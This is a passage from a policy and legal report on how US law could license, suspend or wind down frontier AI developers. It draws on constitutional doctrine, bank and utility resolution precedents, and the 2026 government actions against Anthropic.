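The text that people produce with a model is a bigger problem for regulators. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the user's own speech. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen depends on the content of the text, and a rule based on content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws meet that standard, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful ways of settling disputes, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A rule against releasing a model that helps novices make biological weapons should be easier to defend than that ban. A rule based on loss of control would be harder to defend, because judges may find the danger too speculative.

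Critics could also argue that compulsory safety tests change what models say on unrelated subjects, since training often has side effects, including political ones. This objection would be strong against a regulator that dictated how to train a model, but weaker against one that tested for a few dangerous abilities and let developers choose their training methods.

Even if a court treated a model as speech, it could uphold a licensing requirement that included clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. That burden conflicts with Jayapal's framework, in which the developer must prove its model safe. Congress could perhaps require the developer to produce test results and then require officials to prove in court that those results were not good enough.

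As of September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software or a model's output is speech, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that it is. They think a law that kept AI research secret would be at much greater risk of being struck down than a licensing requirement, because the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

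### How much can Congress leave to officials?

Congress may let an agency work out the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently. In 1943 it upheld the FCC's power to license radio stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and in 2025 it declined to tighten the test in a case about telephone subsidies. A law that required officials to refuse a license to any developer whose models posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would be more precise than the radio standard.

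Courts now require clear evidence that Congress meant to let an agency decide a question of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a general power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal to other fuels. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license general-purpose models without a new law. That law should state plainly that officials may refuse a training run, block a release or revoke a license, though it could let them set the tests.

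Writing the tests would take time. The White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take 240 days with a 60-day comment period, or 360 if a complex rule needs 180 days for comments, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress can waive most of these steps, and courts sometimes let agencies skip them for good cause, as they did after the September 11 attacks for rules that revoked pilots' certificates on security grounds. But a hastily written rule is easier to challenge as arbitrary.

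### What hearing would a developer get?

The government generally may not take away a valuable license without notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Georgia once suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers who were in an accident and did not post security for the damage, and it refused to consider whether they were at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for a clergyman who needed to drive for work, and a frontier developer would have far more at stake in its license than he did.

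To decide how much procedure is required, courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, and the government's interest, including the burden of extra safeguards. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterward. The Supreme Court accepted this in a 1947 case in which a federal official had taken over a savings association before hearing from its managers. An AI regulator could therefore probably suspend a dangerous training run immediately, but it would normally need to hold a hearing before permanently revoking a license.

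A company that has never held a license has a weaker claim, and so may one whose license has run out. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when a state university declined to renew it. Mark and Scher therefore recommend licenses that lapse unless the government renews them. The benefit would be limited because, under the general law on agency procedure, a holder who applies for renewal in time keeps the old license until the agency decides. The same law normally gives holders written notice and a chance to comply before revocation, unless the holder broke the rules willfully or public safety requires faster action. Congress would have to override these provisions if it wanted licenses to end on schedule.

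### Can Congress approve companies by name?

Jayapal wants Congress itself to approve every developer worth at least $1 billion. Congress created the early national banks one at a time, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). But unlike those banks, which did not exist until Congress chartered them, the AI developers would be asking to continue a business they already had.

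Congress can change a company's legal rights only by passing a law, which the president must sign unless two-thirds of each house overrides a veto. The Supreme Court enforced this rule strictly in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). If Congress voted on each license, developers would therefore need the president's approval as well, so the vote would not keep the White House out of licensing decisions.

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. A federal appeals court in Washington has found that two recent laws were meant to prevent harm and not to punish. In 2018 it upheld a ban on government use of software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in 2024 it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A law that closed one AI developer might survive if Congress had good evidence of danger. It would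 be much less likely to survive if members of Congress had said they were punishing the company for its politics.

If Congress never voted, there would be no law to challenge. A developer could argue that Congress had irrationally singled it out. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed such a claim from a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of land before connecting the water supply, though it had asked the neighbors for only 15 feet. But the government wins these cases if it had any rational reason for the difference, and it could easily find valid reasons to treat two AI labs differently.

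No court has decided whether Congress can require an existing company to obtain its own Act of Congress to keep operating. A safer design would have an agency decide under published standards and leave Congress free to overturn the decision by passing a law.

### What would happen to the Delaware corporation?

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can almost certainly regulate any company that sells AI across the country. Congress already sets some rules for the boards of Delaware corporations. After the Enron scandal, for example, it required companies listed on stock exchanges to have audit committees of independent directors.

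Congress could leave each developer as a Delaware corporation and add a federal license. State law would then fill any gaps, as it does for national banks. Or Congress could require each developer to become a federal corporation, as a state bank can by converting to a national one. In the 1860s few state banks wanted to convert until Congress put a 10 percent tax on the banknotes they issued.

A full federal charter would give every developer's directors the same duties, and companies could not escape them by reincorporating in another state. But Congress would also have to write or borrow rules for shareholder votes, mergers and lawsuits against directors, which Delaware's courts have spent more than a century working out. Investors would face years of uncertainty for little gain in safety. Congress could get most of the same benefit from a single provision stating what the directors of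 a licensed developer owe the public, regardless of state law. Shareholders might argue that the change took their property. That claim looks weak, because Congress often changes the rules for existing businesses, but nobody has tested it against a duty of this kind.

The choice between a license and a charter matters most when a developer loses its permission. If officials revoked a license, the Delaware corporation would still exist and still own its models, computers and contracts. If they instead revoked a charter that had created the company, somebody would have to take these over.

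### Would officials shut down a company that hospitals rely on?

In March 2026 the Defense Department ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. Although it had just called the models a significant risk to national security, it allowed up to 180 days to remove them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hospitals have fewer engineers than the military and would probably need at least as long to remove a model.

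The military might also resist the closure of a lab it wanted to keep. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that when Anthropic asked judges to suspend the order in April, they weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against the military's control over how it obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. The department won, and it could make the same argument against a licensing agency.

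In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before any foreign person anywhere could use two important models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, S&P Global (2026) reported. But both models were new and Anthropic could still offer its older ones, so this was a much smaller step than closing the whole company.

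If labs doubt that officials would ever revoke a license, a smaller penalty may deter them better. In the example of the two labs, a lab gains 3 by rushing while its rival holds back. Suppose officials catch 80 percent of offenders and a lab that loses its license loses 8. If officials revoke the license in only a quarter of the cases they catch, a rushing lab expects to lose 1.6 (80 percent of 25 percent of 8), which is less than it gains. With a penalty of 4 imposed on every lab caught, the expected loss rises to 3.2, enough to outweigh the gain.

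### How regulators close a bank over a weekend

Bank regulators can credibly threaten to close a bank because they can do so without cutting off its customers. When a bank is close to failing, the FDIC usually invites healthier banks to bid for it in secret. On a Friday, the agency that chartered the bank closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver, to take control from the directors and shareholders. FDIC staff secure the records over the weekend, and on Monday the branches normally reopen under the buyer's name. If there is no buyer yet, the FDIC can run a temporary "bridge bank", as it did with Silicon Valley Bank.

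This works much less well for the largest financial companies. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008 with more than $600 billion in assets, nobody had a plan for taking it apart, and panic spread around the world. In 2010 Congress required the largest banking companies to write "living wills", plans for closing them quickly without a public rescue. If regulators find a plan inadequate, they can restrict the company's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks and temporarily limited Wells Fargo's expansion when it failed to correct its plan in time.

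Regulators have never had to use a living will for one of those eight banks. In 2023 the Swiss authorities had a plan for closing Credit Suisse but arranged its sale to UBS instead, because they feared that using the plan would cause a wider panic. Still, requiring a company to explain how it could be taken apart is useful even if nobody ever follows the plan, because it gives the company a reason to become simpler.

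### The six steps for PG&E

Regulators cannot close an electric company over a weekend and move its customers to another. So when the California Public Utilities Commission let PG&E leave bankruptcy in 2020, it set out six steps of increasing control over the company.

| Step | What happens | One possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PG&E submits a plan to correct the problem and reports on its progress | Too little progress on safety work |
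| 2 | The commission oversees the company more closely, and its chief risk officer appears every quarter | An accident that destroys at least 1,000 buildings and seems to result from bad management or broken rules |
| 3 | An independent monitor can oversee the company and must certify its plan | Loss of its safety certificate |
| 4 | A chief restructuring officer takes full charge of correcting the problem | Three years in a row without a safety certificate |
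| 5 | The commission seeks a receiver to run the company in the public interest, without power to sell it | Failure to carry out the plan from step 4 |
| 6 | The commission reviews PG&E's license and may add conditions or revoke it | A receiver finds, after at least nine months, that safe service cannot return this way |

The commission can skip steps. It has used only step 1, starting in April 2021 over PG&E's neglect of trees near its most dangerous lines. That August the commission's president wrote to PG&E about an inquiry into whether to move it to a later step, but PG&E stayed at step 1 and left the process in December 2022 after completing the required corrections, according to CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. Officials had said they hoped never to reach a review of the license, Utility Dive reported.

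PG&E's experience shows that an early step can get a company to correct a specific fault, but it is little evidence of whether the later steps would work. The early step also took 20 months, which is far too long for an AI lab. The most useful idea is that officials can replace the people in charge while the service continues. Thames Water has kept its license despite its debts and penalties, which shows how hard it is to threaten the service itself.

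An AI law could allow a partial suspension, which has no equivalent for electric companies. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes separate licenses for large data centers, for training models and for deploying them. If a lab broke the rules, officials could suspend its training license and leave its deployment license in place. The lab would have to stop work on its next model, but customers such as hospitals could keep using the current one. The suspension would hurt a lab that was racing competitors but cause its customers little trouble, so labs would have good reason to believe officials would carry out the threat.

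### What an orderly shutdown would need

If suspension failed, someone would have to wind down the lab. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the people in charge try to raise as much money as possible for creditors, which could mean selling the weights to a reckless buyer. An AI law would instead need a receiver with powers like the FDIC's, who could sell the weights only to a licensed developer and could lock away or destroy any that were too dangerous to sell. Creditors would object to losing such a valuable asset, and a court might make the government compensate them.

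The receiver would need to control every copy of the weights from the first hour. The lab's living will would have to list where each copy was, including those on cloud companies' computers, and who held the encryption keys. The lab would have to keep it up to date, since it may make new copies every week. Within a weekend, the receiver could replace the keys, stop all training and cut off the former managers' access.

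Customers would need continued service, and the comparison with banks is weakest here. A new owner can safely take over a failed bank's accounts, but if officials closed a lab because its model was dangerous, they could not leave that model running. Officials could therefore require each lab to keep an older, approved model ready to take over. They could also require hospitals and banks to show once a year that they could switch to another supplier.

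If running the older model costs $15 million a day and customers get 180 days to leave, the total would be $2.7 billion. Keeping 300 essential employees for half a year at an annual salary of $1 million each would add $150 million. A lab that lost its license might be unable to pay, so the law could require each lab to set aside about $2.85 billion in advance. The New Consensus plan for a public takeover would provide an owner if no acceptable buyer came forward.

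The staff could be the hardest part of a lab to keep. A receiver can offer bonuses but cannot make anyone stay, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees quickly threatened to leave together. The researchers would probably go to rival labs and take their knowledge with them. Closing one lab might then speed up the others, unless the same limits on training applied to all.

### Was Anthropic punished?

A government that can close companies can also use that power to win favors from them or punish critics. The events of 2026 are a useful test because the government took two different actions against the same developer.

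Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began when the department demanded that suppliers accept any lawful use of their AI. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then excluded Claude under two separate laws, and Anthropic sued over each. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

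In September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department on the exclusion under the other law. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation, and that it had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, Krumins and Ligon (2026) write in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

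Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the military's need to rely on a supplier. That is a serious concern when the government buys AI, but it would not justify refusing a license, because the government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to decide who may do business with anyone else. Neither court considered whether a licensing agency could shut down a developer over the same disagreement.

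The June restrictions came closer to licensing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department probably relied on a power to warn companies privately about exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used that power for chips going to China, but never so broadly. Its reason for singling out Anthropic was also unclear, so some people suspected a connection with the earlier dispute.

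Other evidence suggests that the government was really concerned about safety. DW reported that two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model at the government's request, and that Commerce withdrew the controls on Anthropic after the company agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. The evidence therefore does not prove that the June letter was a punishment, but the government kept its reasons secret, so outsiders had no good way to tell.

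Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not needed to approve the letter, although they review ordinary export licenses. He added that AI companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. Jayapal, who questioned Kessler at the hearing, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, according to S&P Global. The Center for American Progress also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of releasing it.

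### Three remedies for political misuse

Published criteria would be the simplest protection. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If the law listed the tests and the passing scores, a company could show that it had done as well as a rival that officials treated better. Officials would still need some freedom to act on unforeseen dangers. The law could require them to publish their reasons within a few days, leaving out details that would help attackers, and could make any such order expire after 60 days unless they renewed it.

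Independent commissioners used to be the standard way to protect licensing decisions from presidential control, but *Trump v. Slaughter* has greatly weakened their independence. The Supreme Court reasoned that officials who write binding rules, decide cases or sue companies exercise the president's power. The Federal Reserve's exemption rests on its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could not claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can probably still require a quorum or a supermajority vote.

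Suppose an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to revoke a license. At least one of the two members from the other party would have to agree. If the president dismissed both, the remaining three could not revoke any license, whether the developer holding it was a critic of the president or a reckless ally. If new licenses also needed four votes, the president could block every applicant by dismissing two members. Congress could reduce the damage by requiring four votes only to refuse or revoke a license, and by letting a simple majority suspend one for a short time.

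Judicial review can help a company that officials have treated unfairly, but it may come too late. The military's 180-day period to remove Claude ended on September 2, and the appeals court ruled on September 25. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", so judges may not closely examine a decision that officials base on national security. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. A licensing law could instead give one court 30 days to decide, access to secret evidence and its own technical experts.

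Courts are least useful against favoritism in granting licenses. A developer that loses its license has a reason to sue, but one that gets a license it does not deserve will not sue over it. Members of the public usually cannot sue either, because they share the risk with everyone else. Congress could address this by letting state attorneys general challenge licenses that officials should have refused.
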